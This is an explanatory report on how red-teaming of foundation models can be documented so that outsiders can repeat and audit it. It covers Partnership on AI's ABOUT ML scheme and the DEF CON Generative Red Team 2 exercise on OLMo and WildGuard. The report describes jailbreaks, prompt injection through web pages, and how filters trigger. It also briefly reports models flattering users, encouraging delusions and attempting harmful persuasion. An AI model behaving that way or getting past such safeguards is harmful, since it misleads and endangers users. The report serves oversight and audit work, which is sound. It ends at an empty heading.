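# Documenting the Red-Teaming of Foundation Models So That Others Can Repeat and Audit It: The ABOUT ML Approach

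## What is red-teaming, and why is it hard for others to check?

Red-teaming means looking for weaknesses in an AI model or system by trying, by hand or with software, to make it behave harmfully. The usual target today is a foundation model, which is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The most familiar examples are the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers red-team these models mostly before release, and the results help them decide whether to release a model and which safeguards against harmful use it needs, such as training it to refuse certain requests or filtering its output.

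The public learns about red-teaming mainly from model reports (often called model cards or system cards), which developers publish to describe a model and its tests. If a model report lists no serious problems, a reader still needs to know what the testers tried, which version of the model they tested, and who decided what counted as serious. That information has to come from the record, meaning everything written down or logged about the test and the model, published or not. If the record lacks detail, nobody outside the company can check the result, and after a few months people inside may not be able to either. General schemes for documenting machine learning, such as ABOUT ML from the non-profit Partnership on AI, are a starting point, but red-teaming has difficulties of its own.

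### One exercise, from aim to finding

An exercise is a single piece of red-teaming with its own aim, participants, target and time limit. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes, from the judges' perspective, an exercise called Generative Red Team 2, held at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas in August 2024. The target was OLMo, a language model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The organisers published documentation that made deliberately unachievable claims about the model, and participants had two days to show where the model fell short of them.

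In principle, an exercise starts from a threat model, a description of who the imagined attacker is, what they want, and what access and resources they have. The threat model at DEF CON was loose, because the organisers gave little direction beyond a three-question rubric on whether a flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the documentation. The 495 participants relied on their own habits instead. Most submissions were attempts to get harmful output past the safeguards, and far fewer tested how well the model did the harmless tasks it was supposed to handle.

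While processing submissions, the judges also discovered that the system being tested was more permissive than they had assumed. It combined OLMo with WildGuard, a separate model that screens for harmful prompts and answers. When WildGuard raised a flag, the system prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, whereas a stricter set-up would have returned a fixed refusal. Participants could not see how the two models were connected. Anyone who later tested OLMo with the stricter set-up would be testing a different system, and might conclude that the DEF CON participants had exaggerated.

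The judge in a red-teaming exercise is the person, rule or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. In this exercise, the judge was a panel from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation. Participants filed 200 reports, and the panel reviewed each like a short scientific paper. It sent most back at the first stage, usually because the participant had shown one instance of a known kind of failure rather than a systematic flaw. Since a language model's answers vary, one bad answer may only reflect an expected failure rate.

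The panel also changed its rules as it went. During the first day it introduced a $50 bounty for an interesting single prompt and kept $500 for systematic failures. By that evening it had stopped paying the $50 for jailbreaks (attempts to get around safeguards by hiding what the user wants), because participants could mass-produce them. The same jailbreak could therefore earn money on the first day and nothing on the second, and a reader given only the number of accepted flaws could not tell that the rules had changed.

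An outside reader can still check the exercise because the software logged every prompt and output from the whole event. Each report consisted of prompts, the model's outputs and an argument that together they contradicted the documentation. The full log meant that participants could not show only the model's failures, and spot checks caught several submissions whose arguments did not match their own data. AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* had also promised independent experts to mediate disputes between participants and the vendor, and publication of all the data shortly after the conference.

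### By hand or by machine, bare model or whole product

The DEF CON participants mostly worked by hand, typing a prompt, reading the answer and adjusting the next attempt. In automated red-teaming, software generates the test prompts, often using a second language model. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues report in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* that both forms reached the large AI companies in 2022. In February, Google DeepMind introduced a language model that generated test cases, and in August, Anthropic reported on crowdworkers who judged for themselves what was harmful.

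An automated exercise is easier to run again because the script and its settings can be saved. People still influence the result, though. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that the instructions they write affect which attacks and harms turn up. Manual exercises depend on what a tester happened to notice, which is harder to record, and they cost more. One industry practitioner told Singh and colleagues that her team red-teamed only major releases and skipped minor updates to save time and money. A published result may therefore describe a slightly older model than the one people are using.

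Testers also have to choose between testing the model alone and testing the whole product. A product adds filters, hidden instructions, search tools and ordinary software to the model, and a real attacker will target whichever part is weakest. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of an app that exchanges data with a weather service or a search engine. Testing the language model alone will not reveal failures that arise from the way these parts interact. Testing only the product can also mislead, because a filter can stop every attack while the underlying model remains just as vulnerable. This matters a lot if the developer also offers the model without the filter.

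### What came over from security, and what did not

The "red" in red-teaming comes from war games. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) trace it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game that the Prussian army took up in the early nineteenth century, with blue pieces for Prussia's own forces and red for the enemy. In the Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation ran for the US government, red stood for the Soviet Union. The US National Security Agency applied the idea to computers in the 1980s by having teams probe the security of classified systems.

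Red-teaming also has roots in hacking. Singh and colleagues describe how governments and the press treated hackers as criminals in the 1980s, how the US Senate invited members of one hacker collective to testify in 1998, and how companies such as Google and Facebook were paying outsiders to report flaws by the early 2010s. Microsoft set up a red team for AI in 2018.

AI developers took the term "red-teaming" from security but adopted less of the practice behind it. In security, the red team and its host first agree on rules of engagement, which set the scope, the threat model, legal protection for the testers and the publication timetable. The red team then has to demonstrate the flaw and argue that it is serious, and the host has to work on a fix. Finally, in a process called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder tells the affected parties privately and gives them time to repair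 the flaw before the public hears of it.

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, find much of this missing from AI red-teaming. They draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red-teaming and 69 about cybersecurity red-teaming, and none of the AI papers reported the preparatory stage at which the parties would agree on rules. Published papers don't fully show what company teams do in private, so the review is better evidence of a gap in reporting than of a gap in practice. Even a gap in reporting is a problem for someone who wants to check a result. Sinha and colleagues also describe a case where poor coordination may have done harm. Researchers found a way to extract training data from models and told OpenAI, which fixed the problem, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

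The DEF CON exercise set out to develop a process for writing and sharing bug reports, like the one software companies have had for decades (Fortune, 2024). Reporting still looked inconsistent two years later, when *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI and found that their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Developers told the researchers that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, the channel through which the person reached it (website, programming interface or another company's product) and the location. Most of the forms ask only for the model's name, or leave the rest to a free-text box. A report with only the name "Claude" could refer to dozens of different systems, so the recipient may be unable to reproduce the flaw.

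Some researchers doubt that AI should copy the practices of computer security. They see AI systems as different in kind from other software, and want separate disclosure centres and bounty programmes with their own rules. McGregor and colleagues lend some support to this view with the example of lawyers who filed court documents citing cases that a language model had invented. Clients and courts were harmed although nobody had attacked the system, so "vulnerability" is an odd word for what went wrong. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers do not care whether a weakness lies in the AI or in the software around it. The researchers' doubts seem well founded about borrowing security's idea of a vulnerability, but much less so about borrowing its practice of recording version numbers.

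### Repeating, replicating and auditing

Others can check a test by repeating it, which means running it again on the same system with the same materials, or by replicating it, which means testing the same claim with newly made materials or a different team. A test is reproducible if its documentation lets others repeat it and get results that agree within the stated uncertainty. It is auditable if an independent reviewer can trace each claim to its evidence and judge it, even without rerunning the test. That reviewer is often a third-party evaluator, a person or organization outside the developer that tests the model or reviews the developer's tests.

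An invented finding shows how these come apart. Suppose a team holds 120 test conversations with a shop's customer-service assistant, and in 18 of them the assistant gives away another customer's address. The team reports an attack success rate, the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful, of 15 per cent. (Setting such a rate beside another team's raises further problems, which are the subject of *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026).)

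Suppose the developer withdraws the model a month later. Nobody can repeat the test, but a reviewer can still audit the result because the team has kept all 120 transcripts, its threat model, the assistant's settings and the judge's written reasons. The reviewer can count the 18 cases, notice that in four of them the assistant made up an address that belongs to no customer, and correct the figure to 14.

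Or suppose the model stays online and the team publishes a script with its 120 opening messages. Anyone can run it and get about 18 leaks, perhaps 13 or 23, since the answers vary. But nobody recorded why the team chose these messages, so a reviewer who repeats the test still cannot judge what the 15 per cent means. The messages may have been the first 120 that came to mind, in which case the assistant leaks addresses rather freely. If they were instead the most successful 120 out of 5,000, it may hardly ever do so.

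Red-teaming is harder to check than an ordinary software test for five reasons. The same prompt can produce different outputs on different runs. Developers change their models and safeguards, so an exercise tests the system only as it was at the time. Human attackers improvise and seldom write down why they tried each new attempt. Judges disagree about what is harmful, and at DEF CON the answer could depend on the user's purpose and on a country's laws and customs. Finally, some findings are dangerous to publish because the details a reviewer needs to confirm an attack would also allow others to carry it out.

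### Is the practice too narrow, or too reassuring?

A cybersecurity practitioner told Singh and colleagues that a red-teamer's job was to tell an organisation it needed a risk assessment, not to attack models. Majumdar and colleagues set out a programme along these lines. They see red-teaming as an exercise in critical thinking that should begin when somebody first proposes a system, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, and continue through design, data and deployment until the system is retired. Prompting a finished model for bad answers is a small part of this. They regard the exercise as a performance if nobody tracks whether the findings lead to fixes. Singh and colleagues, who interviewed 26 people and observed three public events, also want a wider scope, but they worry more about who gets a say, because public exercises let people judge a system only after a company has built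 it.

Red-teaming has been criticized as false reassurance since at least 2024, when Feffer, Sinha and colleagues wrote in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". The paper grants that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private. CSET points out that red-teaming can prove that a model has a weakness but can never prove that it has none, yet people often hear "we red-teamed this model" as a guarantee.

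Practitioners mostly accept this point but continue red-teaming because they have few alternatives. A foundation model can produce an almost unlimited range of outputs, and a fixed set of test questions covers very few of them. One practitioner in AI safety told Singh and colleagues that red-teaming made up for the lack of good evaluations. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), written from experience at Microsoft, acknowledges the concern that red-teaming is too narrow and describes a practice that emulates real attacks on complete systems. This is a team's account of its own work. It is decent evidence that a large company can red-team many whole products, but no evidence that most exercises elsewhere are like this.

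A developer could at least record how narrow an exercise was by naming the target and the threat model. CSET also suggests that tests of whether safeguards work should include a version of the model without them, for comparison.

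## What is the ABOUT ML approach to documentation?

ABOUT ML is a Partnership on AI project on what developers of machine learning systems should document about them, and how to make documentation a routine part of the work. The name stands for Annotation and Benchmarking on Understanding and Transparency of Machine Learning Lifecycles. A system's "lifecycle" runs from its first design to its maintenance after release. The Partnership released version 1.0 of the project's main text, the ABOUT ML Reference Document, in 2021, before the large AI companies had taken up red-teaming of language models. The text contains very little on deliberate attacks. Using ABOUT ML to document red-teaming therefore means extending it, and some parts need more extension than others.

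### Where the project came from

*ABOUT ML* (Raji and Yang, 2019) presented the project at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Organisations were already promising transparency (47 of 50 statements of AI principles mentioned it), but they had no agreed way to put it into engineering practice. Researchers had proposed several documentation templates, modelled on things like nutrition labels and the electronics industry's safety data sheets. These ranged from one page to more than ten. A team that wanted to document a system had to choose among them and decide for itself what transparency meant for its product.

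The Partnership on AI set out to combine these proposals, and most of the questions in its *Compiled List of Documentation Questions* come from four of them. Datasheets for datasets, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, cover why people made a dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and what others should or should not use it for. Data statements, by Emily Bender and Batya Friedman, describe the people behind a collection of language data, including the speakers' and annotators' age, gender and native language. Model cards, by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, give a model's version, intended uses and performance, with separate results for different groups of people. FactSheets, from researchers at IBM, cover a whole AI service, including its purpose, testing and latest update.

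The Partnership's list groups questions by the paper they came from, so it is still several overlapping questionnaires. The Partnership called the list incomplete and said it might merge the questions into a single list later.

Raji and Yang also noticed that most of the corporate contributions to the earlier work came from large multinational companies. Civil rights organisations and governments had seldom taken part, and nobody had recorded what the people affected by these systems wanted to know. Much of the project's elaborate consultation process was an attempt to correct this.

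### A process as well as a document

In ABOUT ML, documentation is both an artifact (the finished document) and a process (the steps people follow to produce it). According to the Partnership on AI's *Literature Review*, the process matters because a team that documents a system only after building it may lose some information for good. Answering documentation questions during development also makes people think about possible harms while they can still change the design.

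Recording reasons as the work happens is probably the most useful idea in ABOUT ML for red-teaming. A human tester may not remember a month later why they made a particular attempt. If they note the reason at the time, a reviewer can later see which attacks followed from the threat model and which were lucky guesses.

The Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Process Guide* sorts documentation questions into four stages of a system's life. During design, the team writes down what the system is for and who created and paid for the data. During development, it describes the training data, the tests and their results. At deployment, it answers questions about unfamiliar data and adversarial attacks. Once the system is in use, the team records errors and updates, and archives the old model. Archiving matters for red-teaming because it lets others repeat a test later.

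The Reference Document also sets out the pros and cons of its recommendations. For example, the Partnership on AI's *Preliminary Synthesized Documentation Suggestions* recommends recording why a team created a dataset. This helps later users judge whether the data suits their purpose, but it might reveal the company's strategy. The document also recommends publishing how and when a model will change, so that customers can plan ahead. A company that misses its deadline may face legal trouble, so the Partnership suggests linking updates to a measured level of performance as well as to a date. It likewise treats risks to security and trade secrets as drawbacks to weigh against the benefits of documentation.

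This format suits a voluntary scheme, since a company can see what each answer will involve before agreeing to give it. The Partnership wanted to offer "an adaptive resource" rather than a rigid list of requirements. But because ABOUT ML has no minimum requirements, a company can answer the comfortable questions, skip the rest and still say it follows the approach. Readers of a model report may never learn which questions the company skipped.

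### Insiders first, outsiders later

*About This Document and Version Numbering* explains why the Partnership put internal accountability first among its goals. A company needs staff time, executive support and tools for collecting information before it can document anything reliably, and the Partnership expected companies to provide these more readily if their own teams benefited. The 2021 text was therefore aimed at "individual champions", employees who might persuade their colleagues to start documenting.

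The next stage is external accountability, in which companies would adapt their internal documents for outsiders after a public discussion with civil society groups, policymakers, users, and people who don't use the systems but are affected by them. Companies would try out a set of disclosures, outsiders would report whether these were enough, and the two sides would revise them until both were satisfied. The Partnership would push for adoption across the industry only after that, starting with its member companies.

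The order is sensible because a company can't show an auditor a record it never made. A full internal record also gives a third-party evaluator something to examine later, even if the published model report is thin. But the plan includes no deadline for moving from one goal to the next, so a company could stop after the first, with better-organised files but nothing new disclosed to the public.

The Partnership on AI recommends more technical detail for engineers and product managers, and less for policymakers, users and civil society organisations. Less detail is reasonable for someone deciding whether to use a product, but a civil society group that wants to check a red-teaming result needs the same detail as the developer's engineers. The Partnership's *ABOUT ML Foundational Resource* suggests that external auditors skim the list of questions to help them determine whether a system is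 "well-documented". An auditor of a red-teaming exercise has the harder job of tracing each claim to its evidence, because a company could answer every question and still report a misleading attack success rate.

### How a suggestion becomes a "best practice"

The Partnership modelled its procedure on how internet standards develop, with repeated drafts and open comment. It planned nine phases, numbered 0 to 8. In phase 0, it sets up channels for public input. It studies the latest research and what organisations currently do in phases 1 and 2, then combines the two into testable practices in phase 3. It then runs pilots (phase 4), collects data from them (phase 5) and revises them (phase 6). A practice becomes a "best practice" in phase 7, once there is enough evidence for it, and in phase 8 the Partnership promotes it as an industry norm.

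The Partnership on AI's *Project Overview* left open how much evidence is enough and made that question a subject for public discussion. The project was only at about phase 2 or 3 when the 2021 version appeared, so its recommendations rested on research papers, comments and discussions, and no organisation had yet tested them in a pilot. By the project's own rules, the 2021 recommendations were candidate best practices, although people sometimes cite ABOUT ML as a set of best practices.

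Three groups could influence the text. Anyone could submit public comments. A Steering Committee reviewed the comments and approved new versions by "rough consensus", a term from internet standards bodies. The committee began with 30 experts, researchers and practitioners from the Partnership's member organisations. The Partnership also worked with the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington on Diverse Voices panels, which consult people whom a policy affects but whose views its drafters might not otherwise hear.

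The panels' comments were the last edits before a release, so the committee could not remove them without notice in its own revisions. The first panels met in late 2019. Panelists wanted developers to talk to communities early and often about why they were collecting data, and to give people a fair way to respond. The process was slow, partly because public comment had to close for several months during each round of panels. Raji and Yang had expected version 1 at the beginning of 2020, but it came out more than a year late. That pace would be difficult in a field where developers change their models every few months.

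### What ABOUT ML asks about attacks

Four of the questions come close to red-teaming, and all four are from FactSheets. Two are "Describe the testing methodology" and "Describe the test results." Another is whether the developer knows of "possible examples of bias, ethical issues, or other safety risks" from using the service. The only one that mentions attacks is "Was the service checked for robustness against adversarial attacks?"

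Even the developer of the shop's leaky customer-service assistant could truthfully answer "yes" to this last question, because the question is only whether anyone checked the assistant, regardless of whether it passed. The answer would be just as true if one engineer had typed five rude messages. A reader would not learn who the imagined attacker was, which version the testers attacked, whether a filter was running, how many attempts they made, who judged the answers or whether the developer fixed anything afterwards.

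The other three questions could fill some of these gaps if the developer applied them to attacks. But they appear in the Partnership on AI's *Evaluation*, which is about ordinary performance: accuracy, the choice of test data and differences between groups of people. A developer could answer them at length without mentioning an attack. And a developer who never looked for problems can truthfully answer the question about known risks by saying it knows of none.

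The text around the questions is better than the questions themselves. When a team connects a model to a larger product, the Partnership recommends "careful commentary" on the system's vulnerability to adversarial inputs and on any protections in place. It also recommends summarizing the system's logs, the processing before and after the model, and the surrounding software. Participants at DEF CON would have learned from such a summary how OLMo and WildGuard were connected. In the same passage, the Partnership warns developers to think carefully before releasing this information, because attackers could use it.

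ABOUT ML's questions about datasets are more useful for red-teaming than its question about attacks, because the prompts, outputs and verdicts from an exercise also form a dataset. The Partnership did not have this kind of dataset in mind, so the table shortens and adapts five questions from the *Process Guide*.

| ABOUT ML's question about a dataset | The same question about a red-teaming exercise |
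|---|---|
| What share of the raw data did the team filter out, and why? | How many attempts did the testers leave out of the reported figure? |
| What instructions did the labellers receive? | What rules did the judge follow, and did they change? |
| Who collected the data, and what did they earn? | Who attacked the system, and what did a successful attack pay? |
| Over what period did the team collect the data? | On which dates did the testers attack, and so which version? |
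| Did the team keep the raw data? | Can a reviewer read every transcript, including the failed attacks? |

The team testing the shop's assistant would explain how it chose its 120 opening messages when it answered the question about filtering. Answers to the questions about instructions and pay would reveal the DEF CON judges' change of rules. But dataset documentation has no equivalent of the threat model, because a dataset has no attacker. It is also little help in documenting an attack that unfolds over a long conversation, where each message depends on the previous answer.

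*Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*, by the Partnership's own researchers (Chang and Custis, 2022), mentions red-teaming once, alongside auditing, as a way to increase transparency besides filling in templates. The paper treats red-teaming as an alternative to documentation and does not address today's need to document red-teaming itself.

### Three pilots

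The first pilot took place in 2022 at an Irish start-up, which *ABOUT ML in Practice* (Chang, 2023) names as Biologit. The company was building an AI product that collected drug safety information from medical journals for pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harmful effects. According to the Partnership on AI's *Improving Documentation in Practice*, the team met the Partnership's staff online every two weeks to go through the start-up's documents and discuss who would read them. Participants also kept a weekly diary between meetings and completed a survey at three points during the pilot.

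Biologit's team had already written an extensive set of documents with the help of ABOUT ML and had followed the guidelines closely, but it was still unsure what it was documenting, why, and for whom. The pilot identified three things to work on: a shared understanding of why documentation was necessary, a clearer idea of its readers, and better coordination inside the company. Bruno Ohana, the company's chief technology officer, said later that its documents had become "more targeted and more relevant".

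This finding suggests a weakness in ABOUT ML as much as in Biologit. If a willing team can work through the guidelines and still not know who its readers are, a list of questions is not enough. Chang and Custis found similar uncertainty when they interviewed 24 practitioners, whose difficulties they grouped under the why, how and what of documentation. One interviewee, who led documentation at a large company, said people who fill in model cards get very little benefit from them.

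However, one pilot is very weak evidence that ABOUT ML works. Biologit volunteered and was keen on documentation from the start, and the pilot had no similar company as a comparison. The organisation that designed the guidelines also ran the trial and reported the results. Most importantly, the diaries and surveys recorded what participants thought of their documents. Nobody tested whether an outsider could check the system more easily with the new documents than with the old ones, which is the result that would matter for red-teaming.

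Two more pilots followed. The Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML in Practice* (2023) describes one with the Centre for Humanitarian Data, part of the UN office that coordinates humanitarian aid (OCHA). The centre arranges reviews of models that predict humanitarian crises. Aid organisations submit a model, and volunteer experts examine its technical quality and ethics. This is closer to auditing a red-teaming exercise than anything at Biologit, because the reviewers are outsiders who depend on what the model's owner gives them.

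Third-party evaluators would recognize the difficulties that came up in the pilot. Reviewers could be unsure whether they were supposed to run the code, and they saw only the owner's submission, which was not a neutral description. Owners might leave out facts that made them look bad, so part of the coordinator's job was to "pry if needed". Reviewers often didn't learn whether their advice had changed anything. Much of this came from workshop exercises in which participants imagined what each party might feel, so it is more useful as a list of problems to watch for than as evidence of how common those problems are.

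Only three people answered the survey before the pilot, and four answered halfway through. The most common complaint changed from unclear audiences and overly technical information to the work of keeping documents up to date. One participant answered "Not yet" when the Partnership asked whether the pilot had helped the organisation reach its goals.

The summary of this pilot also appears to contain a small mistake. Its description of the method refers to a team of six at "a startup preparing a product launch", but OCHA dates from 1991 and has more than 1,000 staff. The passage probably came from the Biologit report, so readers can't be sure how the OCHA pilot ran.

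The third pilot was with Intuit, a large financial software company, and looked at its intake review for responsible AI (Tanjaya, *ABOUT ML in Practice*, June 2024). Tanjaya's *Documentation for Better Transparency*, published the same month, summarized the lessons of all three pilots. One piece of advice in the Partnership on AI's *How Better AI Documentation Practices Foster Transparency* was to start by mapping what the intended readers want and what stands in their way, with those readers taking part if possible. For a red-teaming record, this would mean asking a third-party evaluator, before the exercise starts, what to log.

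It is unclear whether ABOUT ML is still active. The last publications under its name seem to be those of June 2024, and its web page still describes a "playbook" of templates as forthcoming, but the Partnership on AI does not appear to have announced an end to the project. The Partnership has continued to work on documentation. In March 2026, its post *Shaping AI Transparency Processes with NIST* discussed a proposal for templates in connection with NIST, the US standards agency. Everyone would use the same basic fields with the same definitions, and each sector would add a "profile" explaining how the fields apply to it. The post mentions finance, healthcare and the creative industries as candidates. A profile for red-teaming would be a natural addition. It would avoid the main weakness of ABOUT ML's list, which has only one question about attacks, worded too generally to describe any particular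 system.

### From machine learning in general to foundation models

The Partnership turned to foundation models in 2023 with its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, which it expanded after public comment. The guidance is its most direct advice on red-teaming. A company selects its type of model and release on a website and receives a list of suggested practices. Some are "baseline", the minimum for following the guidance, and others are "recommended" extras. The lists are longer for more capable models and wider releases.

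Red-teaming is part of the baseline for the most advanced models when a company offers them through a controlled interface. The company should use its own staff and independent experts, and repeat the work throughout development. It should choose outside testers who have a reason to find flaws and enough independence to report them. It should then deal with the risks that red-teaming uncovers, adjust its release plans and "responsibly disclose findings".

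The company should also publish a "key ingredient list", which can include the model's computing power, number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts), architecture, approach to training data and documentation. The Partnership also wants companies to disclose the methods, criteria, results, limitations and gaps of their evaluations before release. Readers can interpret a clean result much better if they know, for example, that nobody tested the model in Arabic or with its filter switched off.

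The baseline also includes a "pre-systems card", in which a company sets out its planned tests and safety evaluations before it develops the model. ABOUT ML's questions include no close equivalent. An auditor could compare this plan with the company's later report and ask about any planned test that is missing. The Partnership notes that practice in this area is still emerging.

The guidance is stronger than ABOUT ML on whether to red-team and who should do it, but weaker on what to write down. It lists no questions about an exercise, and a company could follow it with a single paragraph in a model report. For the most advanced models, a company may also leave items off the key ingredient list if sharing them carries "sufficient risk of harm". The guidance includes no test for sufficient risk and doesn't specify who judges it, so in practice the company decides. The Partnership leaves out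 this exception for openly released models with a narrow purpose, such as music generators. For those models, testing whether users could remove the safety features after release is only a recommended extra.

Both schemes are voluntary, but a company that followed both would have a better record than one that followed only one. ABOUT ML would contribute detailed questions about data and the habit of documenting work as it happens, and the deployment guidance would contribute the duty to red-team and to report gaps.

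The Partnership has since checked how well companies document their models' effects, but only the effects after release. In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* (2025), Pratt and Tanjaya examined four practices: sharing information on how people use a model, supporting research on its effects on society, reporting incidents and breaches of the rules, and sharing user feedback. They found that companies collected some of this information but generally did not share it, even in summary. Anthropic's reports on how people use Claude were an early exception. Part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed who should document what, so each organisation could hold another responsible.

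These incident reports don't measure whether companies follow the advice on red-teaming, but outsiders need them to check a red team's work. A red team in effect predicts how a system will fail or how people will misuse it, and outsiders need the reports to compare that prediction with what happened. If the reports showed that most of the harm came from ordinary users receiving bad advice, outsiders would know that an exercise spent mainly on getting past safeguards, like the one at DEF CON, had concentrated on the wrong thing.

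The Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) found some improvement. It covers 13 organisations and draws on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. The leading companies had made significant progress in sharing usage information and moderate progress on the other three practices. The rest of the field had made only limited progress in reporting incidents. (Its progress on usage information is hard to state, because the report's web page rates it "Limited" in one place and "Moderate" in another.)

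The public now knows more about how people use AI and how it may affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. Companies report child sexual abuse material, but the frequency of other kinds of misuse remains unknown. They have also put more effort into collecting feedback about security than about broader safety. Companies increasingly share information privately, encouraged by voluntary commitments and recent laws. This may well help recipients respond to threats, but it gives outside readers nothing to compare with a published red-teaming result.

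## What must be known about the model that was tested?

A reader has to know which system a red team attacked before comparing the team's findings with later incidents. Under ABOUT ML, documentation should include a model's version and the date of its latest update. A foundation model's answers also depend on hidden instructions, settings and filters, and a company can change any of these without changing the model's name.

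### Version and date

Developers sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send prompts and receive answers. Each request includes a model name, which may refer to a snapshot (a fixed version) or be an alias that the developer can redirect to a newer version at any time. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used the alias "deepseek-chat" for ten successive releases over nineteen months. A tester who recorded only that alias could have tested any of the ten.

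Newer versions can be easier to attack than older ones. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports attack success rates of 2.72 per cent for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 8.19 per cent for its successor, Fable 5.1, although the attacker model also changed between the two rounds.

A single product can also contain several models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them. OpenAI keeps training the router on signals such as when users switch models. If an attack on ChatGPT fails one month and works the next, the router may have sent it to a different model.

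### Was it the version that people got?

Developers often test a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before training is finished. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) says that all its evaluations used a "near-final release checkpoint". According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR, a non-profit evaluator, had seven days with an earlier checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that OpenAI had tested a substantially worse model than the o1 it released.

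If the testers used a different checkpoint from the one released, a less capable checkpoint makes the released model look less dangerous than it is, while one with unfinished safety training makes it look easier to attack. Similar training also does not guarantee similar weaknesses. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that a jailbreak that worked on one model might not work on another trained separately with the same data recipe. Those models were small, and two separate runs probably differ more than two late checkpoints from one run, but the finding is still a good reason to ask which checkpoint the testers used.

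Readers can seldom tell which version of a model was tested. Abraham and Bucknall examined the public documents of nine developers, and only Anthropic named a fixed snapshot that outsiders could call through the API, but some of its figures were the highest across several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 used the names "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" without linking them to the dated snapshots in its API. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in the report.

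### System prompt, settings, tools and safeguards

The system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer or the company deploying the model places before the user's message. For every request that reaches Grok 4 Fast through the API, xAI filters the input and adds a fixed reminder of its safety policy. Testing without the reminder might make the product look less safe than it is. System prompts can also change suddenly. In 2025, altered system prompts reached users of Grok on the social network X three times, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). Two of the incidents were attributed to rogue employees and the third to a bad update.

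Sampling settings control how the model picks each word. The main one is temperature. At 0, the model always picks the most likely next word, and at higher values it picks less likely words more often. A test at temperature 0 may miss failures that users encounter when a product uses a higher temperature.

Tools such as web search or email let a model do more damage, and they also give attackers another way to manipulate it. An attacker can, for example, hide instructions in a web page that the model reads (prompt injection). VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* reports that Anthropic's models resisted 96 per cent of such attacks when using tools, and 99.4 per cent with additional safeguards. Attacks therefore succeeded 4 per cent of the time without the additional safeguards and 0.6 per cent with them, so a reader who doesn't know whether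 they were on could misjudge the success rate by a factor of almost seven.

The record should also describe what each safeguard does when it triggers. At DEF CON, WildGuard's warnings led the system to prompt OLMo again rather than return a fixed refusal, and a note that the filter was "on" would not have shown this. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (Longpre, Biderman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 250 tools and resources and concluded that the field needs better ways to evaluate whole systems as well as models.

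### The route to the model

Most researchers test through the API because it is cheaper and easier to automate, while most people use an app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5. A simulated user expressed delusional or conspiratorial ideas, and research assistants graded each answer. Through the API, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery or encouraging the delusion, as in the ChatGPT app. In the app, it suggested outside help 40 times as often.

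With GPT-5 the gap was smaller and in the opposite direction, so testers can't estimate what app users would see by adjusting API results by a fixed amount. The study was small and its graders agreed only moderately. But OpenAI had presented the API versions as a way to study the models in ChatGPT, and a tester who relied on that description would have misjudged both models.

The hosting company matters too. Microsoft's Azure service adds a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not. Hosts may also store a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory (quantization), which can change its answers. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI disclosed each model's precision.

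### Training data and later training

If a model fails to explain how to make a poison, it may have refused, or it may never have learned the answer. If it never learned the answer, the test does not show whether its safeguards work, and the same attack could succeed if the model were given a search tool. The reviewer therefore needs to know whether the developer removed dangerous material from the training data. The reviewer also needs to know whether the data contained the test prompts, because red teams often take these from public collections and a model can learn to refuse those exact wordings.

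Training a model on red-team findings can help fix the problems, but it makes the old test less informative. Suppose the developer of the shop's assistant trains it to refuse all 120 of the team's opening messages. The attack success rate could drop from 15 per cent to zero while the assistant still gives away addresses to anyone who words the request differently. A replication with new messages would reveal this, but only if the second team knows which messages the developer used in training.

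Test results can change a lot between versions of the same model. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) measured how often models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, tried to persuade people on harmful topics. Google's API moved through three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro during the research, and in categories such as physical violence the last version's rate of attempts was about 50 percentage points lower than that of the earlier ones. The paper attributes the improvement partly to its own research. If Google trained on the study's topics, those topics would no longer be a fair test of Gemini.

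### Why the same prompt can get different answers

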